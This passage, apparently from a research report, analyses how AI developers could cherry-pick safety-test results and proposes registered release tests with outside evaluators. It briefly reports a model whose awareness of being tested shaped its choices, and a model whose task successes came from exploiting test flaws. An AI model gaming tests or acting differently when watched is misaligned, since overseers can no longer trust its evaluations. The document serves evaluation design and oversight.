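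These bounds apply only to the kind of prompts in the test. A clean result also means little if the testers would have failed to draw out the capability even from a model that had it. Kaur recommends trying the same procedure on a model known to have the capability. If a procedure draws out harmful behaviour from 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones, a failed attempt divides the odds of danger by nine. If it also draws out harmful behaviour from 85% of acceptable models, rather than 10%, a failed attempt divides the odds by only 1.5.

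### Reporting the worst result

Reporting the highest score among several model snapshots, as Anthropic does on many dangerous-capability tests, also guards against missed dangers. Suppose a developer must add safeguards if its model answers at least 30% of 400 questions about a dangerous skill correctly. A model with a true score of 33% would fall short of 30% by chance about 9% of the time. If the developer tests ten equally capable snapshots and uses the highest score, it will almost never miss the danger.

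Guarding against missed dangers causes more false alarms. A model with a true score of 27% has about a 10% chance of reaching 30% in one test. If ten such checkpoints are tested independently, the chance that at least one reaches 30% is about 65%. That chance would be lower if the checkpoints answered the same questions and tended to make the same mistakes. Frequent false alarms delay useful models, and staff may learn to explain alarms away.

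A developer can clear some false alarms by retesting the final model on fresh questions, with the null hypothesis that its true score is 30% or more. The alarm stands unless the new data reject that hypothesis. A model with a true score of 27% would pass only about a third of the time with another 400 questions, but about 84% of the time with 1,600. A model at or above the 30% limit would have at most a 5% chance of passing. The developer should plan only one retest, because repeating it until the model passed would be cherry-picking again.

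Reporting the worst result is conservative only for claims about how dangerous a model might be. A developer who compares the old model's worst score with an ordinary score for the new one will exaggerate the improvement. The worst result can also understate the danger if every checkpoint was tested with weak prompts or refused to answer.

### Letting costs set the error rates

The 5% significance level and 80% power that researchers often use don't measure how harmful a mistake would be. Tyson, Pedroza and colleagues (2016), in *Stopping guidelines for an effectiveness trial*, advise trial planners to first consider how to weigh a treatment's benefits against its hazards. AI safety testers can use the same approach to set the threshold for an alarm about a model.

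Suppose 100 of every 1,000 tests involve a real danger, with an effect of 2.5 standard errors, and the other 900 involve no danger. Missing a danger does as much harm as 100 needless delays, and each false alarm causes one needless delay. The table shows the expected results for several thresholds, with total harm measured in delays.

| Alarm threshold | Missed dangers | False alarms | Total cost |
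|---|---|---|---|
| 2.576 (corrected for ten tests) | 53 | 4.5 | 5,300 |
| 1.645 (ordinary 5% test) | 20 | 45 | 2,000 |
| 0.29 (lowest cost) | 1.3 | 350 | 480 |
| 2.02 (lowest cost with four times the data) | 0.14 | 20 | 34 |

The third threshold comes from a rule that Kaur derives. Under this rule, a developer should release a model only if the test result is at most 1/(*L* × *O*) times as likely for a dangerous model as for a harmless one. Here *L* is how many times worse a missed danger is than a delay, and *O* is the odds before the test that the model is dangerous. With *L* = 100 and odds of 1 to 9, the limit is 0.09, which corresponds to a threshold of 0.29.

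At that threshold, 39% of the harmless cases set off an alarm. A rate that high means the test is too weak for the decision, and the last row shows that more data would reduce both errors. The formula doesn't include the number of tests, which supports Vaccaro and colleagues' case against strict corrections. But a developer that adds many tests for far-fetched dangers should start with lower odds that each danger is real. If only 1% of tests concerned a real danger, the best threshold would rise from 0.29 to about 1.25.

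The direction of the null hypothesis doesn't affect the best threshold. If the null hypothesis is that the model is dangerous, the threshold in the third row has a significance level of 1.3% and passes 61% of harmless models. The same threshold has a significance level of 39% and a power of 98.7% if the null hypothesis is that the model is harmless. The direction matters when a developer fixes the significance level by convention and lets the other error rate depend on how much data it collects.

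The result also depends on whose losses count. A developer bears most of the losses from a delay, while much of the harm from a dangerous model falls on other people. If the developer treated a missed danger as only ten times as bad as a delay, its best threshold in the original example would be about 1.21, and it would miss about 10% of real dangers instead of 1.3%.

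## What can a developer leave out of the count?

An error budget covers only the tests a developer counts against it. Suppose a developer reports five attempts at the release test, each at the 1% level and on fresh prompts. If every version was exactly at the 10% limit, the chance of at least one false pass is 1 − 0.99⁵, or 4.9%. Now suppose the developer privately ran the release test ten times for each attempt, with new prompts each time, and recorded only the best result. The chance of at least one false pass in those 50 runs is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or 39.5%.

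| Private runs behind each recorded attempt | Chance of a false pass over five recorded attempts |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9% |
| 2 | 9.6% |
| 5 | 22.2% |
| 10 | 39.5% |
| 20 | 63.4% |

Readers see the same five attempts at 1% in every row. (The increase is smaller if the private runs all use the same prompts, because then only the randomness in the model's answers differs between them.)

The developer could have counted all 50 runs and kept the total chance of a false pass at 4.9% by testing each run at the 0.1% level. On 1,000 prompts, that lowers the most harmful answers a passing run can have from 77 to 70. A model with a true rate of 7% would then pass a given run about 53% of the time instead of 82%. Even a developer whose model is safe therefore has a reason to leave runs out, because counting them all makes the model more likely to fail each one.

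### Private practice and discarded results

A developer can leave out tests it runs on its own practice questions before the official prompts are drawn. Suppose it trains 50 versions, picks the one that does best on the practice questions, freezes it and runs the official test once, at the 1% level. Even if all 50 versions are exactly at the limit, the chosen one has only a 1% chance of passing, because its luck on the practice questions doesn't carry over to prompts drawn afterwards. The same would be true if the developer had trained 5,000 versions and kept no record of the practice scores.

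This works only if the official attempt uses prompts as fresh as those in any other attempt and its result stands, even when it is a fail.

Statisticians call this data splitting. They use one set of data to choose what to test and another to test it. Grosso, Rodríguez-Benítez and Lyons (2026), in *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics*, similarly recommend that particle physicists who use machine learning to search data for anything unusual treat any finding as a lead and test it on independent data.

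Letting the result stand is probably the hardest condition to meet, because test runs do go wrong. A grader crashes, or a server cuts answers short, and the developer has a good reason to void the run and repeat it. The trouble is that people look harder for such reasons after a failure. If a developer voids a fraction *v* of its failed runs and repeats them until a result counts, a 1% test has a false-pass rate of:

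0.01 / (1 − 0.99*v*)

Voiding half the failures roughly doubles the rate, to 2%, and voiding nine in ten raises it to 9%. Each decision to void a run may look reasonable by itself, and the developer may sincerely believe it has published every valid result. A simple safeguard is to have someone who doesn't know the score decide whether a run was valid.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

The best-documented case of selective publication in AI comes from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard. Users ask a question, compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The votes determine each model's Arena score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about 2 million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025.

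"The Leaderboard Illusion", a 2025 study of Chatbot Arena, reports that some providers could test several private variants of a model at once and publish only the score of their preferred one. To count the variants, the researchers collected about 5,800 comparisons from January to March 2025, along with the models' answers about their own identity. They attributed 27 private variants to Meta, shortly before it released Llama 4, and 10 to Google. They attributed another 16 to Meta on a separate leaderboard for models that process images. They found none from academic laboratories.

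These counts show that Meta could have selected a lucky score, but not how much it gained, because the researchers couldn't see the private variants' final scores. To estimate the possible gain, they submitted two identical copies of one of their own models without telling the leaderboard's operators. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so a 17-point gap is ordinary noise. A provider that kept the higher score would have gained four places without improving its model. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them, though some of that gap may reflect a real difference between the versions.

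With noise of this size, the best of 27 equally good variants would score about 20 points too high on average. The paper's simulation suggests larger gains, but the paper gives inconsistent figures for them: about 100 points from 10 variants in one passage, and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. The simulated variants also differed in true quality, so part of any gain came from finding a better model.

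The leaderboard's operators objected to the simulation for roughly this reason when they replied to the paper in 2025. They also said that they publish scores only for models that providers release to the public. That rule stops a provider from advertising the score of a variant nobody can use, but the provider can still test 27 variants and release the one with the luckiest score. "Final snapshot" reporting leaves the same gap in system cards.

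Private testing also let providers see the questions. When Singh and colleagues tested three variants instead of one, the share of the leaderboard's prompts they collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. In a separate experiment, raising the share of Arena data in the training mixture from zero to 70% increased the win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. The leaderboard therefore met neither condition for harmless practice, since providers could discard official results and learn from the prompts.

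Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard, and they disclosed this. They recommended that the operators permanently publish every score, including those of private variants, and limit how many variants a provider can test at once, perhaps to three.

Chatbot Arena measures which answers people like, and the evidence from it doesn't extend to safety tests. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) treats the testing of many variants as a concern that might arise for safety tests in future, and cites no case where it has. Its examples of companies hiding safety evidence come from other industries, such as the drug company Merck obscuring worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years. The lack of a known case in AI is only mildly reassuring, because a developer could discard failed safety tests without leaving any data on a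 public website for researchers to collect.

### Searching in many places

A developer can also keep an accurate count of its attempts and still choose among many ways of measuring the same model. It chooses the harms, the prompts, the grader and the limit, as well as how long the model may reason before answering and which tools it can use. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) calls such choices hidden degrees of freedom.

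Physicists have dealt with a similar problem for decades. When they look for a new particle of unknown mass, they scan a range of masses for an excess of events. The more masses they check, the more likely it is that one will show an excess by chance. They call this the look-elsewhere effect. The local *p*-value is the probability of a chance excess at least as large as the observed one at a particular mass, and the global *p*-value is the probability of one anywhere in the range. When the ATLAS experiment found the Higgs boson in 2012, the local *p*-value was 1.7 × 10⁻⁹ and the global one was 1.7 × 10⁻⁷, about a hundred times larger.

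Grosso and colleagues explain that an anytime-valid test solves the problem of repeated looks at the data, but not that of searching many particle masses. If a bettor places a separate bet at each mass and reports only the most profitable one, the usual guarantee no longer applies.

Suppose the developer in the release test can choose between two graders, two levels of reasoning effort and two sets of tools, which makes eight configurations. If the true rate is 10% in all of them and the results are independent, at least one will pass a 5% test about 34% of the time. In practice, the results would be correlated, so the chance would be smaller.

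A betting test can allow for this if the developer divides its money before the test starts. The developer gives each configuration 12.5p instead of £1. If the combined total reaches £20, that is evidence that the model is below the limit in at least one configuration. To make the claim for a particular configuration, the developer needs that configuration's 12.5p to grow to £20, a 160-fold gain. This is the same as splitting the 5% budget equally. The developer could also give more money to the configurations it considers most important, if it does so in advance.

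The correction requires a list of everywhere the developer might have looked, and Grosso and colleagues show how hard it is to agree on one. A student who analyses one graph counts the masses on that graph. The head of a laboratory might count every search anyone there has run, which would make the same excess look much less impressive. Physicists usually correct only for the analysis they are publishing, and the review recommends stating exactly what the correction covers. An AI developer could similarly state whether its 5% covers one kind of harm, one model or all the models it tests in a year.

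Physicists use a very strict standard to allow for searches that nobody counts. They usually claim a discovery only at five standard errors, which a chance fluctuation at a given mass exceeds about once in 3.5 million tries. The convention dates from 1968, when Arthur Rosenfeld estimated that the field was producing at least 100,000 potential false signals a year. At that rate, chance would produce a five-standard-error result only about once in 35 years. The guidelines for randomized trials in AI evaluation also recommend a stricter significance level than usual, 0.5%, for new causal claims. A strict level gives a release test some room for uncounted runs. At 0.1%, for example, 50 uncounted runs would have a less than 5% chance of producing at least one false pass.

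A strict level doesn't help when the configurations have different true rates. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 6% of prompts when it reasons briefly without tools, and to 14% when it reasons at length with them. A developer that tests only the first configuration will almost certainly get a pass, and the pass will be correct for that configuration. Testing more prompts would only confirm that result, which doesn't apply to users who have the second configuration.

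McCaslin and colleagues describe a version of this problem in tests for dangerous capabilities. Some developers report results only for models with safeguards in place, so the models may look less dangerous than they would be if someone bypassed the safeguards.

The choice of limit can have the same effect. A score of 9.5% on 1,000 prompts fails a test with a 10% limit but passes one with a 12% limit, where the pass mark is about 10.3%. A developer that sets the limit after seeing the score can make almost any model pass.

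The choice of which harms to test may matter most. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that when the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on a set of tests someone built. The paper also distinguishes users who ask for something harmful, such as instructions for self-harm, from users who mean no harm but could easily come to harm, such as those asking about a drug dose. A model could refuse every request of the first kind and still give dangerous answers to the second. If the developer tests only the first kind, no statistical correction will reveal the omission.

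A test may also measure the wrong behaviour if the model recognises it as a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic's automated audit rated 43% of its transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 as showing that awareness of being tested shaped the model's choices.

### Verdicts without a pass mark

To calculate a false-pass rate, the developer needs a rule that assigns every possible result to a pass or a fail. Many published verdicts have no such rule. In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic calls a saturated test on influence campaigns inconclusive. A test is saturated when models score too close to the maximum for it to distinguish between them. The description is sensible, and a fixed pass mark on such a test would mean little. But an error budget can't cover the verdict, because nobody can work out how often a dangerous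 model would receive it.

An inconclusive result is harmless if the developer treats it as a fail. The risk is that the developer releases the model anyway, on other grounds. Suppose the release test uses the usual pass mark of 84 harmful answers, and the developer calls anything from 85 to 100 inconclusive. A model exactly at the limit passes about 5% of the time and gets an inconclusive result about 48% of the time. If the developer releases half of the models with inconclusive results, this model has about a 29% chance of release, although the formal test still has a 5% error rate.

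The developer could fix this by deciding in advance that an inconclusive result doesn't count as a pass, or by naming a second test to settle the matter and giving it a share of the budget. *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, Anthropic's guidance for a $5 million grant programme, covers part of this by asking applicants to state precisely what counts as a pass or a fail.

Some decisions will still need judgement, as Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 4.6's research skill did. The error rate of such judgements can be measured. Grosso and colleagues retell a story from the physicist Luis Alvarez about a program called GAME, which hid an experimenter's real graph among a hundred simulated ones that contained no new particle. The first experimenter to use it picked two simulated graphs as significant and dismissed the rest, including the real one.

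A developer could do something similar by mixing the candidate's test results with those of models known to be unsafe, removing the names, and counting how often its reviewers clear an unsafe model. Even if they never cleared one, the developer would need about 60 well-understood unsafe models to show with 95% confidence that the reviewers' error rate is below 5%, and few developers have that many. The exercise would still help show whether the reviewers can tell the two groups apart at all.

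### What reporting standards require

McCaslin and colleagues propose STREAM, a standard for what developers should publish about their tests for dangerous chemical and biological capabilities. They consulted 23 experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society. Several of STREAM's requirements would expose choices that can make a model look safer than it is.

| Choice | What STREAM requires in the report |
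|---|---|
| Version | The exact version or versions tested, and which safeguards were active |
| Prompts and tools | How the testers tried to get the best performance from the model |
| Grader | How the grading criteria were made, and whether anyone checked an automated grader against people or other graders |
| Score | Representative figures such as the mean or maximum, the uncertainty and the number of runs |
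| Pass mark | Which results, if any, would establish or rule out a capability of concern |
| Conclusion | What evidence would prove it wrong, and whether the developer registered this in advance |

Developers should also report how much time they had before deployment to interpret the results, and any notable disagreements about what the results mean. If a detail could help someone build a weapon, the developer can show it to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publish that body's statement instead.

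The requirement to state the number of runs comes closest to covering discarded results, but a developer could take it to mean only the runs behind the published score. The checklist doesn't explicitly require developers to report how many earlier versions failed the same test or how many official runs they voided. A developer that reported the best of ten private runs could therefore fill in most of the checklist truthfully. To check an error budget, a reader would need a list of every official run in order, including failures and voided runs. The list would have to give the version, significance level, number of prompts and result for each run, and the reasons for voiding any of them.

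OpenAI's advice on third-party evaluations concentrates on the test set-up. The company recommends disclosing the tools, the effort allowed and the cost. For controlled comparisons of two systems, it also recommends keeping the tasks, scoring and budget fixed and choosing the set-up in advance. This would prevent a tester from trying several set-ups and reporting the most flattering one.

Current reports fall well short of these standards. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 100,000 published results covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. Of the model, benchmark and metric combinations, 96.5% lacked at least one basic detail needed to reproduce the result, such as a generation or prompting setting. Only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, so readers had nothing to compare it with. Where several organisations had reported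 the same metric, their scores differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold about half the time.

Missing details make cherry-picking hard to detect, but they are not evidence of it. Different settings can also produce different scores without anyone choosing the best. In *EvalCards*, Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025) found details missing when they tried to complete standard reports for existing models. They recorded a safety score of 80.6 for one version of the open model OLMo 2, but not the metric used. They had no safety results for Qwen3-4B-Base, although developers have less reason to run safety tests on a base model, which has not yet had post-training.

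Better forms would solve only part of the problem. Reuel and colleagues designed their cards around information that already appears in published documents, because evaluators rarely fill in long new forms. They leave pilot runs and commitments made before testing to separate preregistration systems. As a result, a card compiled from published documents can't reveal a run that the developer never published.

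## Who could keep the count, and would developers follow the rule?

Nobody can count unpublished runs afterwards, so someone has to record them in advance. Medical researchers do this with public registers. Before a trial enrols its first patient, the company or institution responsible for it enters the treatment, the planned number of patients and the main result that will be used to decide whether the treatment worked. If the results never appear, the entry still shows that someone planned the trial. The main American register, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000. In 2005 a group of leading medical journals began to refuse to publish new trials whose sponsors had not registered them in advance.

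The register entry is short, and a longer protocol sets out when researchers will check the results, the thresholds for stopping, and the analysis. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* describes two standards for protocols, SPIRIT and its extension for medical AI, SPIRIT-AI. SPIRIT-AI requires researchers to plan how they will handle updates to the model.

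During the trial, a data monitoring committee keeps the interim results from the sponsor. A statistician outside the sponsor's team prepares a confidential comparison of the treatment groups for the committee. The sponsor sees only general information, such as how many patients have enrolled, and receives the committee's recommendation to continue, change or stop the trial.

A trial of the weight-loss drug Contrave shows what can happen when interim results get out. The trial tested whether the drug caused heart attacks, strokes or cardiovascular deaths. At the first look, 35 patients on the drug had suffered one of these events, compared with 59 on placebo. The drug's maker, Orexigen, was supposed to keep this result confidential but disclosed it in a patent document in 2015. By the second look, the totals were 90 and 102, as Steven Nissen and colleagues reported in 2016. Between the two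 looks, the drug group had 55 events and the placebo group 43. The trial ended early after the disclosure, without settling the question.

Regulators allow a trial to change course if the sponsor planned the change in advance. The FDA's 2019 guidance on adaptive designs covers group sequential tests and more complicated designs, such as those that drop a treatment group partway through. Sponsors should specify beforehand when they will analyze the data, what changes they might make and which statistical method they will use. They should also show that the design controls the chance of a false conclusion, assess how much it might bias the estimated benefit, and explain who will see the interim results. In June 2025 the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which brings together drug regulators and companies, released a draft guideline called E20 for public comment. The draft applies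 much the same principles internationally, and under it sponsors should justify choosing an adaptive design over a simpler one.

Neither document lets a sponsor alter the drug's molecule after disappointing interim results and continue the same trial, which is roughly what retraining a model would mean. But the division of labour could carry over to AI. The sponsor writes the plan, other people see the data, and a regulator that has read the plan can refuse approval if the sponsor departs from it.

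### Does registration work?

Companies that want to sell a drug in the United States have to tell the FDA about their trials before they know the results. In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (2008), Erick Turner and colleagues used the agency's records to find what medical journals had left out. They identified 74 trials of 12 antidepressants. The FDA considered 38 positive, and journals published 37 of those. Of the other 36, journals published only 3 as negative results and 11 in a form that suggested the drug had worked. The remaining 22 were unpublished.

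A doctor who read the journals would therefore have found 48 apparently positive trials out of 51, or 94%, when the true figure was 51%. The published trials also made the drugs look about a third more effective. The researchers could not determine whether companies had failed to submit the negative results or journals had rejected them. The FDA had a nearly complete list of trials all along and the journals still misled their readers, which shows that registration does little for the public if only the regulator consults the register.

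In 2022 Turner and colleagues repeated the study for four newer antidepressants. Journals had accurately reported 7 of the 15 trials (47%) that the FDA did not consider positive, up from 11% for the older drugs. Public registration may have helped, but so might embarrassment over the first study.

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of treatments for heart disease, all funded by one American government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards. The later researchers had to register their primary outcome in advance, while the earlier ones could more easily choose it after seeing the data. Twelve of the later trials found a significant benefit on some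 other cardiovascular outcome, so their success rate might have looked much like the earlier one if the researchers had been freer to choose.

This is weak evidence that registration caused the change. All the registered trials were recent, so the comparison can't separate the effect of registration from that of other changes around 2000. Ordinary care for heart disease had improved, which makes it harder for a new treatment to show an extra benefit, and researchers may already have found the treatments with large effects. Kaplan and Irvin ruled out some other explanations, though. For example, the share of trials that used a placebo had not changed, and industry funding made no difference to the success rate.

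Researchers also depart from their registered plans. In 2009 Sylvain Mathieu and colleagues found that the published primary outcome differed from the registered one in 31% of 147 adequately registered trials. A 2019 study by Ben Goldacre and colleagues compared 67 trials in five leading journals with their plans. On average, the papers correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes and added about five outcomes without disclosing that they were new. The team sent correction letters about 58 of the trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters.

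Many clinical trial sponsors don't report their results on time even when the law requires it. Nicholas DeVito and colleagues (2020) studied 4,209 trials that were due to report on ClinicalTrials.gov. Only 41% met the one-year deadline, and 36% had not reported at all. The FDA could impose fines of more than $10,000 a day but had not yet fined anyone.

Registration seems useful mainly because it lets outsiders detect missing or altered results. It is much less reliable at preventing them unless someone compares each publication with its registry entry and can impose a penalty.

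### What outside assessors can see

AI's closest equivalent to a monitoring committee is a group of outside assessors who began working inside the leading companies in late 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

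The terms differ considerably. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) summarises the arrangement at Anthropic. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* are the assessors' own accounts of the arrangement at OpenAI, and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes further details.

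| Assessor | What it can see | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, six staff | Internal tools, with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk teams | Its findings, without a veto. Anthropic can require redactions in predefined categories and decides what falls into them |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, six staff for four months | At first, selected models and checkpoints, training data, test results and records of changes to training | Two reports. OpenAI can ask for confidential material to be redacted, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
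| Transluce at OpenAI, six weeks | A handful of models, selected alignment tests and many transcripts of earlier training and test runs | A report on released models only. OpenAI can ask for non-public information to be redacted |

METR's first assessment at OpenAI covers the company's largest reinforcement learning run. METR can sample checkpoints from that run and read its test transcripts and monitoring records. Goodfire studies the models' internal workings, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

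In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the nonprofit METR explains that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the report, and that it redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still freely publish its main conclusions, disclose that this evidence had been redacted, and disagree with the company. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

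That dispute was about a threshold that required a lot of judgement. A record of release tests would contain much less that a company could reasonably call a trade secret. A competitor couldn't learn how to train a model from the numbers of attempts, prompts and harmful answers, though it might learn that a launch is running late.

OpenAI's programme has drawn criticism because its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September that outside evaluators would get employee-like access. Transluce says its access is not comparable. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the AI safety researcher Sydney Von Arx objected that only two of the groups seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects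 to deepen its relationships with the groups over time.

Access to employees matters for counting tests because an engineer's memory may be the only evidence of a discarded run. Apollo's staff can't publish what employees tell them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may report that and explain how it limits its conclusions. So if an employee tells Apollo about a hidden run, the public might learn only that some information is missing.

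None of these terms gives an assessor a complete log of release tests or custody of a sealed set of questions. METR's access at OpenAI comes closest to a log, but it covers only one training run. Transluce comes closest to holding the questions, because it can run some of its own tests on the models it sees. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends using private or newly written tasks where possible and reporting the number of attempts and retries. That number covers the tries a model gets within one test, not the number of versions a developer has tested.

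The assessors also depend on the companies to some extent. OpenAI approves Transluce's embedded staff and decides on requests for more access. However, Transluce accepts no payment for the pilot and will publish which requests OpenAI declined. METR is funded by donations, but AI companies give it access and tokens for its evaluations and research. Sponsors often appoint and pay the members of medical monitoring committees too, but a medical sponsor also has to satisfy a regulator.

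### A protocol for release tests

The medical model suggests dividing a release test among the developer, a public registrar and an outside evaluator that holds the questions. It could work like this:

1. Before its first official attempt, the developer registers the test. The entry states the kind of harm, the source of the prompts, the grader, the limit, the model's settings and tools, the planned looks, the total error budget and the maximum number of attempts.
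2. For each attempt, the developer freezes a version of the model and sends the registrar its fingerprint, a short code calculated from the files that changes if anyone alters them. The fingerprint covers the safeguards and surrounding software as well as the weights.
3. The registrar numbers the attempt and charges its share of the error budget before anyone draws a prompt.
4. The evaluator draws fresh prompts and runs the frozen version on them. An independent statistician carries out the looks, and the developer sees no results until the attempt ends.
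5. If something goes wrong, a reviewer who doesn't know the score decides whether the run counts.
6. The registrar publishes every result within 30 days, including failures and voided runs.
7. The developer releases only a version whose fingerprint matches one that passed.

Suppose a developer applies this to the test with a 10% limit. It allows itself ten attempts at 0.5% each, with 2,000 prompts per attempt. A version passes with at most 165 harmful answers. A model with a true rate of 7% would do so about 99% of the time. The public record might look like this:

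| Attempt | Share of budget charged | Harmful answers in 2,000 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 241 | Fail |
| 2 | 0.5% | 187 | Fail |
| 3 | 0.5% | 149 | Pass |

The register shows that the third version passed after two failures and that the developer has used 1.5% of its 5% budget. The drop from 241 to 149 is almost five standard errors, so the retraining almost certainly helped. Without the register, the developer could have published only the last row.

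A voided run can be repeated at the same level, provided that the fault had nothing to do with the answers. A random server crash qualifies, but a filter cutting off harmful answers doesn't. The register should also state in advance how reviewers will treat answers that a model obtained by cheating, because their decisions can greatly change the result. OpenAI's playbook describes a METR test of GPT-5.4, which initially suggested that the model could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. When METR excluded successes that came from exploiting flaws in the tests, the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

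All evaluators should use the same registrar. Otherwise, a developer that failed with one evaluator could go to another and start again with a full budget. A government body seems the natural choice because it doesn't need to win developers' business, but it would have to protect details that could help someone build a weapon.

Keeping the questions secret is hard because the prompts have to reach the model. If the model runs on the developer's servers, the developer can record them. The evaluator could run a frozen copy on its own hardware, but the developer will be reluctant to hand over weights worth billions of dollars. Using each prompt in only one attempt is simpler, because the developer gains little from recording it.

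### Feedback, later changes and the fear of failing

Developers need to see a model's harmful answers to fix them, so a verdict of "fail" alone is little help. Using fresh prompts for every attempt mostly solves this problem. The evaluator can share all 2,000 prompts and answers once an attempt ends, because no later attempt will use them. Ten attempts would require up to 20,000 prompts. Pass-or-fail feedback is necessary only when prompts are too scarce to be used just once.

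A release test comes too late to catch some dangers. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final checkpoint could not have prevented incidents like the one involving Hugging Face, because they arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst risks may appear while a company is using a model internally, and they depend on the company's monitoring and procedures as well as on the model. This is a good reason to add an earlier registered test before staff can use a new model widely, but not to drop the release test, since the protocol doesn't restrict other testing.

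Models also change after outsiders test them. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said that outside assessors of its o3 model had received both early checkpoints and final launch candidates. The fingerprint would show which version a result belongs to. It would also reveal changes to the surrounding software, which can matter as much as the weights. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face said in October that better software could let a weaker model outperform a stronger one, as EconoTimes reported.

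However, applying the fingerprint rule rigidly would be dangerous. If users discover a new jailbreak, the developer should block it the same day, without waiting for 2,000 graded answers. The registered plan could allow urgent fixes immediately and require a test within a month. A non-inferiority test would be enough for minor updates, provided the evaluator always compares them with the version that passed the full test, to prevent bio-creep.

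A strict rule could also lead a developer that fears a published failure to test less, or to describe every test as practice. The protocol takes this into account by leaving practice tests private and uncounted. But the developer might still avoid looking for unfamiliar dangers that could give it a reason to delay. Separate duties to report serious risks would have to cover those dangers, because a register of planned tests can't.

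Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of verifying and auditing is premature, because companies don't yet make standardised safety claims that anyone could clearly confirm or refute. Nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful model would try to escape human control, and training may only have taught models to do well on the existing tests. For such risks, registering a pass mark would give a false impression of precision. The protocol suits narrower claims, such as the rate of harmful answers to a defined class of prompts. For broader claims, publishing the evidence and letting outsiders argue about it seems more useful for now.

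### What an unsafe developer could gain

The false-pass rate also affects who takes the test. Aleksey Tetenov's *An Economic Theory of Statistical Testing* (2016) analyses a regulator judging a product whose maker knows more about it than the regulator does. The maker pays for a trial and profits only if the regulator approves the product.

Suppose an attempt at the release test costs a developer *C*, a pass is worth *B*, and the developer knows that its model is exactly at the limit. It passes with probability α, so its expected gain from an attempt is:

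α × *B* − *C*

The attempt is worth making whenever α is greater than *C*/*B*. If an attempt costs $1 million and a pass is worth $1 billion, this ratio is 0.1%.

| Error rate for the attempt | Expected gain from one attempt |
|---|---|
| 5% | $49 million |
| 1% | $9 million |
| 0.1% | $0 |
| 0.01% | −$0.9 million |

At 5%, the developer would lose its $1 million 19 times out of 20 and still make a large profit on average. With unlimited attempts, it would need 20 on average, so it would spend about $20 million to gain $1 billion. Tetenov calculated that an average late-stage drug trial costs about 15% of the profits from approval. The usual medical standards are therefore strict enough to discourage companies from testing drugs they know to be useless, at least in the average case. AI tests are much cheaper relative to what is at stake, so a 5% level borrowed from medicine would not have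 the same effect.

An error budget for the whole series helps. Under the 6/(π²*r*²) schedule with a 5% budget, the fifth attempt has a level of 0.12% and the sixth 0.08%. The unsafe developer would therefore make at most five attempts and would have about a 4.4% chance of passing one of them. To discourage even the first attempt, the level would have to be below 0.1% from the start. At a level of 0.1%, a safe model with a true rate of 7% would still pass a 4,000-prompt test more than 99% of the time.

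Discouraging unsafe developers also makes a pass more informative, because a smaller share of the submitted models, and so of the models that pass, are unsafe.

In *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (2022), Stephen Bates and colleagues extend the idea to rewards that depend on the strength of the evidence. They prove that a developer with an unsafe product can't expect to profit if its reward is never more than its stake multiplied by an e-value from the test. If the developer stakes $1 million and the e-value is 20, it may earn up to $20 million. To earn $1 billion, it needs an e-value of at least 1,000.

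For AI, this suggests that a regulator could let developers release a model in stages, with a small release at the 20-fold level and a full one at the 1,000-fold level. In the test that bets on a 7% rate, a model whose true rate is 7% would take about 540 prompts on average to reach the first level and about 1,250 to reach the second. It would be hard to keep the value of the small release below $20 million, since even a limited launch might attract far more than that in investment.

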